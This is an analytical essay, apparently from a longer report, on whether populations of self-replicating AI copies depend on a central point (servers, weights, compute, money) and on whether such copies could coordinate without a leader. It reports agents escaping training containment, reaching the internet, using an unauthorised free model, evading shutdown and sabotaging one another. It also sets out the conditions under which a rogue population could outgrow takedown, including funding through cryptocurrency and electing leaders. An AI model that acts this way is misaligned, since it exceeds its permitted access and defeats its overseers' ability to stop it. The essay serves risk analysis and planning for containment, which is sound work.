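Premise 3 of the argument about AI copies is that each copy carries everything it needs to continue. Strictly speaking, none does, because every copy needs a computer to run on, electricity, and an owner who leaves the computer on. Whether the population has a center depends on how many copies share a supplier. If a thousand copies all run on one company's servers, that company is a center because it can stop them all, even though no copy directs the others. If they run on a thousand machines with different owners, each owner can stop only one.

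### What a copy depends on

Copies with the same weights and instructions already have the equivalent of a shared set of beliefs and may need no further orders, so their most likely centers are material.

| What the copy needs | Who could cut it off | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model, reached over the internet | The company | Every copy that uses the model, unless it can switch to another |
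| Its own file of weights | Whoever controls the machine that stores it | One copy |
| Weights to install on new machines | A website that hosts them | No running copy, but perhaps some new ones |
| A rented computer | The cloud company | Every copy on that company's machines |
| A hacked computer | Its owner | One copy, or a few |
| Money | Whoever controls the account | Every copy that pays from the account |
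| Accounts with online services | The service | Every copy that uses the account |

A copy can escape one of these dependencies and still have others. A copy that runs its own weights does not need a company's model. But if it rents its computer and pays from an account it shares with a hundred other copies, the cloud company or whoever controls the account could stop it along with many others.

The dependencies also differ in how many organizations would have to act. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction for ordinary business agents. An organization that runs every agent in a system can control the whole system, while control over agents that operate on the public internet with no central authority depends on shared rules and collective action. An AI company can end its own service on its own authority, but cutting off hacked computers might require thousands of owners to notice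 that something was wrong.

### Agents that call a company's model

Many agents send a request to a company's servers for every step they take, so they stop if the company stops answering. As long as Claude's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, Anthropic can stop every copy of Claude. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run in multiple data centers and suggests that a rogue AI might be too widely distributed to turn off, but the number of data centers matters less than who controls the software in them.

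The company would have to work out which requests came from uncontrolled agents. Closing one account would stop only the copies that used it. Turning the model off for everyone would stop all of them, but it would also cut off every ordinary customer, so the company would probably hesitate unless the danger was clear.

An agent might also switch to another supplier. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem with help from an older model, GPT-3.5. The account it was supposed to use had run out of credit, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. Opus was still running on Anthropic's servers, so it had not replaced its own center. But an agent that consists mainly of text files, like the OpenClaw agents discussed in *Personality self-replicators*, might be able to keep running by switching models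 in this way. To stop it, several companies and anyone running a downloadable model as a service would have to refuse its requests at about the same time.

A company remains a center only while it keeps its weights secret. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it, so a single leak could permanently end the company's ability to switch the model off. According to 80,000 Hours, in May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to their weights, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no publicly known protection of this kind. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the security of weights.

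### Copies that run downloaded weights

No company can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Air and colleagues used such models in their replication experiments and write that each copy had no external dependencies once the transfer was complete. That is true of the software, but each copy still ran on a machine whose owner could have unplugged it.

Making new copies may require a supplier that running copies don't need. In a minority of successful replication attempts, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, instead of copying them from its own machine. The website is not a center, though, because the agent could still have copied the weights on its own machine if Hugging Face had removed the file.

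Computers are harder to replace. The copies needed machines with powerful graphics chips and plenty of storage, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers on the internet have suitable chips. Renting a suitable machine instead costs $1 to $2 an hour ($168 to $336 a week) for Qwen3.6-27B and $5 to $8 an hour ($840 to $1,344 a week) for the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider agents that would earn this money themselves. An agent can pay its own way if its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its costs over the same period:

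expected revenue ≥ model + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, making payments, and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would pay for the cheapest machine for the smaller model, with $32 left for everything else, but for less than a quarter of the cheapest machine for the larger model.

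Most attempts to make agents earn money have gone worse. Qu and colleagues report that even leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the freelance projects in one test. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing in four attempts when it had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible. Newer models may well do better. Some copies would also need no income, because they would run on stolen computing power or have a human sponsor.

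An agent that does earn money has to keep it somewhere, and banks generally want to know who their customers are. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that people can open cryptocurrency accounts and transfer funds without identification. They warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency could create "unstoppable autonomous agents", though they say researchers still need to work out which of these threats are realistic. Even an agent with its own cryptocurrency would need to buy computing from companies that accept it, and governments can regulate those companies.

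Qu and colleagues describe three ways copies could hold money. If each copy has its own wallet, there is no common account to close. If all the copies share one wallet with the developer who released them, the developer can withdraw the funds and leave them unable to pay for computers. In the third arrangement, each copy has a private wallet and sends part of its surplus to a second wallet shared with the developer. Emptying the second wallet would not take money the copies need. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers would profit from them. If developers choose a single shared wallet, early populations of copies may have a center much like a terrorist group's financier.

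### Evidence from tests and incidents

The debate over whether AI agents could replicate began before anyone had shown an agent doing so by hacking. In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a threat it called rogue replication. Air and colleagues credit METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Chris Rohlf had published a skeptical essay about three weeks earlier, so he was responding to the general idea, not to METR.

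In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) considered replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, because companies could isolate their agents with well-understood security tools and no model at the time could find and exploit software flaws well enough to take over other machines. Rohlf saw money as less of an obstacle, since a sufficiently capable agent could probably pay for its computers by doing small online jobs. Since then, agents have improved at hacking faster than this forecast implied, but they have struggled to earn money.

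The replication experiments of May 2026 showed that the hacking barrier had weakened, but only against easy targets. Air and colleagues gave each practice server a single, simple flaw and none of the defenses a real company would have. They also stored login details where real servers rarely keep them and told the agent which machine to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, poorly defended servers with the right chips. The experiments' success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an attempt would succeed on the real internet.

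An agent that can replicate may not try to. Air and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which success at replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously, but people could still tell an agent to do it.

METR's more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

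The motive was probably mundane, since companies train models to complete difficult tasks and extra computing power can help them do so. Keeping a deployment going would have been much harder than starting it, because the agents would have had to take many steps without a serious mistake and then survive an investigation. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a model could do this. According to 80,000 Hours, he estimated that the company would catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most, if the model took enough actions to achieve anything meaningful.

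These conclusions deserve some caution. The companies could withdraw from the study without anyone being told, and METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its findings from March may no longer hold.

A deployment inside an AI company has plenty of computing power nearby, but one organization controls all of it. An incident at OpenAI shows the value and limits of this central control. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run was supposed to be working with a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation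 of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days.

Because OpenAI controlled the machines, it could stop every copy, including those that had done nothing wrong. But its safety plan had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. A company can be a center and still be slow to use its power, either because it does not know anything is wrong or because its controls do not work. In October OpenAI said it would no longer let its most advanced models access the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

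The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment supported by more than 30 countries, judged in February 2026 that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a lasting escape from human control, but that those abilities were improving. Agents have since replicated in a laboratory and left closed environments at OpenAI. These results weaken the judgment but don't overturn it, because none of them showed the ability that would matter most here, which is for a population to keep running while people try to shut it down.

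### Copies must appear faster than people remove them

Qu and colleagues distinguish an agent that pays its own way on a single host from one that can copy itself to others. The first stops when its host shuts it down, however much money it has. The second can persist through its descendants if

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them. A copy that fails to start does not count as a new one.

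Suppose a population gains 12% and loses 10% of its copies each day. It grows by 2% a day and doubles in about 35 days. If it instead gains 10% and loses 12%, it shrinks by 2% a day and halves in about the same time. In both cases the authorities remove at least a tenth of the population every day, so they could not tell from the number of copies removed whether they were winning.

The removal rate may also fall as the population grows, because investigators can handle only so many cases. Suppose the population still gains 12% a day, but investigators can remove only 100 copies a day. Gains and removals balance at 100 / 0.12, or about 833 copies. A population of 500 would gain 60 copies and lose 100 on the first day, and would be gone in nine days. A population of 1,000 would gain 120 and lose 100 on the first day, and would grow faster every day. A single copy would take about two months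 to become 833 if nobody removed any.

Early detection therefore matters a lot, since the same effort that ends a small population cannot stop a large one. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found that AI companies had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so a population might have time to grow even after someone noticed it.

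Nobody has measured either rate for AI copies outside a laboratory. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, but copies could not keep multiplying at that speed. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than 16 million in a day, and suitable machines would run out long before then. Air and colleagues more usefully compare the replication time with the median of ten days that organizations take to detect an intrusion, which suggests that the first copies might have days in which nobody was removing them.

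### A flaw that most copies share

The condition from *Self-Sovereign Agent* assumes steady removal, as if investigators found one copy after another. But a flaw shared by the copies can cause a common-mode failure that removes a large part of the population at once. If it eliminates 99% of the copies, the survivors have to multiply a hundredfold, or double about 6.6 times, to restore the original number.

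| Net daily growth | Time to double | Time to recover from a 99% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 days | 463 days |
| 2% | 35 days | 233 days |
| 5% | 14 days | 94 days |
| 10% | 7 days | 48 days |

If the surviving copies grew by 2% a day, one successful attack on a shared flaw would gain the authorities more than seven months. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to double over days, which is closer to 10% a day, and at that rate the attack would gain less than two months. The authorities could also use the time to close the security holes the copies had been spreading through, and then the survivors might not recover at all.

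Common-mode failures are much more likely to eliminate a small population than a large one, because a small number of survivors might die out by chance. Suppose the survivors still produce an average of 12 new copies for every 10 that the authorities remove, and that each copy's fate is independent of the others'. In the standard mathematical model of births and deaths, a population of n copies then has a (10/12)ⁿ chance of eventually disappearing. After a 99% loss, a population of 100 would have one survivor and an 83% chance of dying out. A population of 1,000 would have 10 survivors and a 16% chance, and a population of 5,000 would have 50 survivors and a chance of about 0.01%.

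The same flaw might work twice, depending on why some copies survived the first time. If they happened to be offline, it should work on them later, and the authorities could keep the population down by using it every few months. But if they survived because they had different software, their descendants would probably have that software too, and the authorities would need to find another flaw.

Rohlf recalls that early computer worms could reach a double-digit percentage of the internet's machines within hours. Two later worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, relied on the same flaw in older versions of Windows, so fixing it blocked a route that both used. Worms on this scale became less common in the 2010s, which Rohlf attributes partly to quicker updates, better detection and a more varied internet. Defenders achieved much of this decline by changing the machines that worms depended on, without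 having to find every copy.

They were not the only cause, however, because attackers also began to save valuable flaws for espionage and to prefer quieter methods. AI copies might also adapt better than worms. A traditional worm stops spreading when people fix the flaws it was written to use, but the agents in the four-country replication experiment found a different flaw on each machine they attacked.

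Rohlf suggests deliberately giving models a common weakness by designing them so that other computers can recognize them or limit what they do. Rohlf admits that bad actors could remove such a feature from a model they had downloaded. The feature would be most useful against copies that escaped by accident, before anyone could modify them.

### An exercise about agents that nobody controlled

Even where a population has a center, somebody has to find it and have the power to cut it off. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise tested whether American officials would know what to do. Smith and colleagues ran it four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. About a third had worked in government, some at very senior levels, and the rest were analysts. In two-hour sessions, they played members of a National Security Council committee advising the president.

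In the first half, the participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital systems around the world. The agents' motive was unknown.

The participants had trouble choosing a response before they knew who had attacked. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before it spread further. A government could not easily do both, and if the attacker was a rogue AI, a week spent preparing for conflict with China would give its copies time to multiply. Participants in every run called for better ways of tracing such attacks.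 They also looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down only the infected machines but doubted that the United States could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to take them offline safely. The government would have needed help from the companies that made and ran the machines, some of them abroad. Participants in some runs discussed building shutdown switches into such products but worried about security and civil rights. So a population can be hard to stop even when companies are able to switch off the machines it depends on, if nobody has worked out in advance who should switch off what.

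The agents in the scenario never communicated. Participants wanted an analysis of their motives and psychology, partly to work out how to talk to them. Research on human groups without leaders suggests that a reply from one agent might not have helped much, since that agent could not have made commitments for the others. A psychological profile would have been useful only if the agents were similar enough for it to fit them all.

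The exercise is evidence about how prepared the United States was in 2025, but cannot show how likely the scenario is. Smith and colleagues wrote a story in which the agents had already spread around the world, the hardest stage at which to respond. Participants might have had much better options if they had learned of the agents when only ten copies existed.

### Responses that would reach every copy

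Michael Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, has separately examined what a government could do if a dangerous AI had already spread worldwide. His *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone. All three have serious drawbacks, and none is reliable.

The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Ordinary buildings can weaken a pulse considerably, so many of the computers might keep working. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, and Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulses could cripple electricity grids that people need, including to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also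 mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet could prevent copies from spreading or working together, but Vermeer expects any shutdown to be incomplete because the network is widely distributed and has many alternative routes. A shutdown would also severely disrupt essential services. A copy that called a company's model would stop when it lost its connection, while a copy with its own weights could keep running on its machine and wait for the connection to return. The shutdown would therefore work best against the agents that a company could have stopped with much less disruption.

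The third option is to build a specialized AI that hunts for the rogue one. This could be more selective than the other two options, but it is speculative, and people might lose control of the specialized AI as well.

The internet and the electricity grid come close to being centers for the whole population, since nearly every copy depends on them, but people depend on them too. Arresting a terrorist group's financier does the public very little harm, while turning off the power could do more harm than the copies would. Vermeer argues that an attack with electromagnetic pulses would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than it hurt people's ability to survive.

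In an interview with Vox, Vermeer complained that people propose "wild options" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved. The paper concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. It deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as separating networks or cutting power to particular data centers, and attempts to deter or persuade an AI. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore do not apply to a population that investigators discover early, while most of the copies still depend on a few companies.

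## Whether AI copies can coordinate without a leader

Price argued that decapitation should work when succession is hard. Succession might be easy for AI copies, because they all have the same weights. If one copy coordinated the others and the authorities shut it down, any surviving copy would be able to take over, so a population could always have a leader without depending on any particular copy.

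Besides the ability to coordinate, a coordinator needs a record of which copies exist, how to reach them and what each is doing. It may also hold the password to a shared account. If only the coordinator stored this information, its successor would have to start without it. Every copy could keep a duplicate, but then an investigator who seized any one machine would learn about the whole population.

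### How computers elect a new leader

Engineers solved much of the succession problem for ordinary software decades ago. A large database often runs on several computers, one of which is the leader and sets the order in which changes take effect. In a common design, the leader regularly signals to the others that it is still working. When the signal stops, another computer becomes a candidate and requests votes. Each computer can vote only once per round, and a candidate needs votes from more than half of the group. If no candidate gets a majority, the computers hold another round. The process often takes only seconds.

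The majority rule prevents two leaders from giving conflicting orders. Suppose nine computers lose some of their connections and split into groups of five and four. A candidate needs five votes, so only the larger group can elect a leader. If the nine split into three groups of three, none can elect a leader until some connections return.

An election therefore needs working communication and an agreed list of members, and an uncontrolled population might have neither. If copies appear and disappear every day, the copies may not know how many votes make a majority. They could form small groups with known members and elect a leader in each, but the result would resemble al-Qaeda's affiliates more than a single organization. A government that wanted to prevent coordination would gain little by shutting down one elected leader after another, and would probably do better to cut the connections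 between copies.

The majority rule also assumes that members may stop working but never lie. Computer scientists call a member that might do anything, including lie, "Byzantine". In the classic version of the problem, a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine, so it takes four members to tolerate one liar. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes systems in which AI agents vote on one leader's proposal at a time and start again with a new leader if the first is Byzantine. Several bad leaders in a row can cause long delays. An investigator who seized a copy might use it as a Byzantine member, much as the FBI used an informer against the Family, and the other copies could not recognize it by its weights.

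### Elections and agreements between AI agents

In *AgentsNet* (2025), Grötschla, Müller and colleagues tested whether AI agents can work out such a procedure for themselves. They placed 4, 8 or 16 agents in a network where each could message only its neighbors. After enough rounds for information to cross the network, every agent had to say whether it was the leader, and the group succeeded if exactly one said yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 96% of the time, and the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku 19% of the time.

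The agents did worse on a task where they had to sort themselves into groups so that no two neighbors were in the same one. The best model succeeded only 62% of the time, and results got worse as the networks grew. These were mid-2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But each agent also had a name, which real copies might lack. Names make elections easier because the agents can agree on a rule such as choosing whoever comes first in the alphabet.

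*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found that groups of small models often failed to agree on a number. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds of messages to settle on any one of those numbers. With no Byzantine (faulty or malicious) agents present, the groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups using a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of their runs, and those using an 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%.

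The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention Byzantine agents, which try to prevent agreement, but in only 59.1% when they warned that some might be present, even though none were. When Berdoz and colleagues added one Byzantine agent to a group of eight honest ones, the success rate collapsed. The group mostly failed because it ran out of time, and the Byzantine agent rarely tricked it into a wrong answer.

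Small models are the easiest to run on ordinary hardware, so these failures are relevant to an uncontrolled population. However, both studies tested what agents can settle in conversation, and a capable copy could install standard election software instead. The results are more informative about questions that no standard program can settle, such as what a vague instruction means after circumstances have changed.

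### Focal points

Copies that cannot exchange messages may still be able to coordinate. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people should look for each other if they lose touch in New York City. Many places would work if both people chose the same one, so each tries to pick a place that will stand out to the other. Schelling called such a choice a focal point. People trying to pick the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger often choose 1, 50 or 100.

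A focal point depends on a shared background. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) notes that a place in New York stands out because its name means something to both people. Copies of one model have the same training, so the same answers might stand out to all of them. Louis Beam assumed something similar about people who shared his philosophy.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so on a question with five options random answers score about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5. When told to coordinate, people averaged 2.18 on the Nottingham questions. Meta's Llama models averaged 2.50 with one another and Alibaba's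 Qwen models 2.14. A mixture of models from different companies did clearly worse than people, so similar models matched one another more easily.

The way the models matched gives less reason to expect copies in different situations to coordinate. One question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever place came first in the list, so two identical copies that saw the list in different orders would give different answers. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. More reasoning did not generally help. One model's reasoning grew longer and more elaborate but often ended in an arbitrary choice, such as the first option.

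### Ten copies and ten tasks

Focal points help when everyone should do the same thing, but many projects need people to do different things, and being identical is then a disadvantage. Suppose ten identical copies each have to choose one of ten tasks without communicating, and a task gets done if at least one copy chooses it.

| How the copies choose | Tasks done, on average | Chance that all ten choose the same task |
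|---|---|---|
| All follow the same rule on the same information | 1 | 100% |
| Each chooses at random | 6.5 | 1 in a billion |
| Each has a different number from 1 to 10 and takes that task | 10 | 0% |

If ten copies each pick one of ten tasks at random, each copy passes over a given task with probability 0.9, so all ten pass over it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. On average, 3.5 tasks are left undone and 6.5 get done. The chance that the copies cover all ten tasks is about 1 in 2,800. Identical copies can't achieve a better average if they choose independently and nothing tells them apart, because any preference they share for certain tasks makes more of them pick the same ones.

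Numbering the copies solves the problem, but somebody has to assign the numbers. If each copy used the last digit of its machine's serial number, some digits would appear twice and others not at all, and the average would be 6.5 again. Each copy could instead get its number from the copy that created it. The population would then need no coordinator until a numbered copy disappeared and left its task undone.

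The copies do much better if they can see which tasks are finished. If all ten choose again at random from the remaining tasks, an average of about 0.2 tasks are left after the second round. The copies will have made 20 attempts to complete ten tasks, but this waste may not matter if computing power is cheap. It matters more when duplicated work causes harm, for example if two copies edit the same file or draw attention to the same account.

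### Experiments with copies that cannot communicate

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested two copies of a Qwen model on both kinds of problem. The copies had ten steps to collect eight targets and could not exchange messages. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one copy chose it, and in the other, only if both did. With ordinary prompting, the copies completed 40.7% of the trials in which they had to choose different targets and 96.7% of those in which they had to choose the same ones.

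When the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's answers, the copies never completed the trials in which they had to choose different targets, whether or not one was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". They chose the same target, failed, changed their choices in the same way and failed again. *LoopBench* (2025) uses a similar problem, in which agents in a ring try to choose a different color from their neighbors, because simple rules without randomness provably cannot solve it.

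Asking each copy to predict the other's choice raised the success rate to 72.7% when the copies had to split up, but lowered it to 86.7% when they had to meet. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the copies had to meet, but only about 30% when they had to split up and each was predicting a copy that was trying to avoid it.

Better instructions did work. Yuan and colleagues told the copies to decide first whether a target called for one agent or two, then to plan how the whole team would divide the work and take the part that matched their own label. Their success rate rose to 99.3% at splitting up and 100% at meeting. So identical copies can divide work without a leader or messages if they all see the same situation and have the right instructions and different labels. Copies scattered across thousands of machines might not all see the same situation.

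In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 short games with 13 models and told each player that the others were running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 equal to a standard game-theory benchmark for players who choose independently. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly every type of two-player game. Smaller downloadable models often did well when players had to make the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when players had to make different choices.

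Coordination was harder in larger groups. With four to six players and three possible actions, most of the downloadable models fell below the benchmark in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two commercial models in these larger games because of the cost, so the results provide little evidence about the most capable systems.

Another experiment showed that knowing about the similarity can backfire. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees the pair a net gain of 5. Letting Bob see the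 animal is the sensible choice with an unfamiliar partner.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, which worked when it played with itself. In one of its games with Gemini, GPT-5.2 played Bob, decided that the light naturally meant a dog, and guessed wrong. Playing Alice, GPT-5.2 at first gave up points to reveal the animal about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it always turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. Bob can't learn which animal it is from a light that is always on, so if he guesses, the pair will be right half the time and average 0 points.

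The model seems to have relied on its copy to understand a meaningless signal. This is consistent with the good results on matching, because the payoffs in most of those games made one answer stand out, while here two meanings were equally good. More capable models are not reliably better at this. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to choose the safe option, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both players a short set of general principles about coordination in advance led them to choose the safe option consistently.

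There is also evidence that coordination improves with general ability. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to play a cooperative game and improved them by having each program play with copies of itself. The programs then set records for cooperation with unfamiliar partners on two benchmarks, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. These results may differ from those of the cat-and-dog study because the programs could practice, which copies could also do for routine work but perhaps not in an emergency.

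### Conventions that spread from pair to pair

Copies that meet repeatedly can create a focal point where there was none. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible answers. For example, it does not matter which side of the road people choose to drive on, but once most drive on the right, everyone has a reason to do the same.

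Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) showed in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* that copies of a model can form conventions with no central direction. They put 24 copies in a group and repeatedly paired two at random. Each copy chose one of ten letters, gained 100 points if its partner had chosen the same letter and lost 50 otherwise. It could remember only its last five games and did not know that it belonged to a group. Each group still ended up using a single letter, and with three of the four models tested it did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 copies agreed about as quickly.

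This is good evidence that a population can agree on something without a leader or an election. But the researchers arranged the meetings and told each copy what its partner had chosen. Uncontrolled copies would need some way to meet and to see the results. The experiment also involved agreement on a single answer, which copies are good at. A convention could also divide work, for instance by assigning each task to the first copy to arrive, but the experiment did not test this.

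A few copies that never changed their choice could overturn a group's convention. Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on one of two letters, then added copies that always chose the other. With one Llama model, about 2% of the group, or one copy in 48, was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With another, overturning the stronger convention took 67%. The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the group was using, so a government might be able to redirect some conventions with very few copies of its own, but it could not count on this without testing the particular model and convention.

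### Teams with and without a coordinator

The experiments above use games. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents need a coordinator for realistic work. It compares several kinds of team with a single agent that has the same total computing budget. In a centralized team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, all the agents discuss the problem with one another. Independent agents work alone, and the system then combines their answers without comparing them. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent.

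| Work | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −42% | −50% |

The decentralized teams did about as well as the centralized ones, and slightly better on three of the five kinds of work. The independent agents did worst on all five. The main handicap was therefore the lack of communication, and the lack of a leader did little harm as long as the agents could talk. On a sixth benchmark, which involved typing commands into a computer, independent agents did about as well as a single agent and centralized teams did 19% worse.

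These results count against the claim that AI copies would be much weaker without a leader. They support it only for copies that also cannot communicate. Leaderless human groups lack both a leader and communication, because cells avoid contact for safety, so studies of them can rarely separate the two effects. AI copies that avoided contact for the same reason would resemble the independent agents, while copies that communicated freely would resemble the decentralized teams but be easier to trace.

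But the teams had at most four agents, and discussion among everyone takes much more communication in a larger group. Four agents have six possible pairs, while 1,000 have nearly 500,000. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built web applications together, the amount of text each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents and rose as more joined. A population of thousands would probably have to split into smaller teams, which would then need a way to coordinate with each other.

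Mistakes also spread further without a coordinator, because a coordinator can catch an error before other agents build on it. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures, with a single agent set at 1. The figure was 4.4 for centralized teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams and 17.2 for independent agents. But this measure did not predict a team's score once the researchers accounted for other factors, such as efficiency, so it may not matter much in practice.

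Some work, such as planning in Minecraft, is better left to one agent. Each step depends on the one before, and teams of agents wasted effort dividing up what a single agent could do in three moves. For work like this, a population of copies has no advantage over one copy, whether or not the population has a leader.

### Whether the copies would stay alike

AI copies keep the advantages of being identical only as long as they stay identical. They start with the same weights, but after a few weeks on different machines, they would have different memories and might have different instructions or have changed their own software.

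In the letter-choosing experiment, a single game is enough to make copies of Llama 3.1 behave differently, even though they have the same weights. When the choice is between Q and M, a copy that matched its partner on Q in its only previous game chooses Q again 99.7% of the time, while a copy that matched on M chooses M again 99% of the time. Two copies with these different histories therefore nearly always disagree.

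Small differences in wording can also change how models respond. Hayler and colleagues translated the cat-and-dog game into German and, in a separate test, replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light. The points stayed the same, but several models changed how often they chose the safe option. Copies that learned of the same event from different websites might likewise respond differently.

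Copies could also change themselves. Qu and colleagues expect a fully independent agent to revise its strategies, tools and code when its environment changes, test each revision and keep those that work. A change that helps on one machine may be useless on another, so separate copies would keep different changes and pass them on. If copies revised their instructions in only 1% of replications, about 40% of lineages would contain at least one revision after 50 generations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Most revisions might be harmless, but nobody would be responsible for checking them. Qu and colleagues also note that agents can damage their existing abilities when they try to improve themselves, which would eliminate some altered copies.

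*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), however, provides evidence on the other side. In it, AI agents played a game in which one describes something so that its partner can identify it. Pairs of people gradually develop their own shorthand, but the agents' wording overlapped almost completely from the start, and just as much in artificial pairs with no shared history. The agents did not need to learn from each other to use the same words, presumably because their training had already given them the same habits.

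Training can also bring copies back to a shared choice after their experiences have led them away from it. When Ashery and colleagues started a group of Llama 3.1 copies on the letter the model was less inclined to settle on, the whole group switched to the other letter without outside pressure. Unlike people who have read a doctrine, copies can also preserve an instruction exactly, as they did in the four-country replication experiment.

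Neither side has evidence that would settle the question. The studies of similarity measure words, letters and moves in simple games, and two copies can use the same words while pursuing different goals. The three copies of Claude that sabotaged one another had the same weights but conflicting tasks. The evidence for divergence comes from equally simple tests, and nobody has published a study of copies that spent months apart and then had to work together. Contact probably matters a great deal, because copies that communicate often can correct small differences before they grow, while isolated copies have only their training and instructions to keep them alike.

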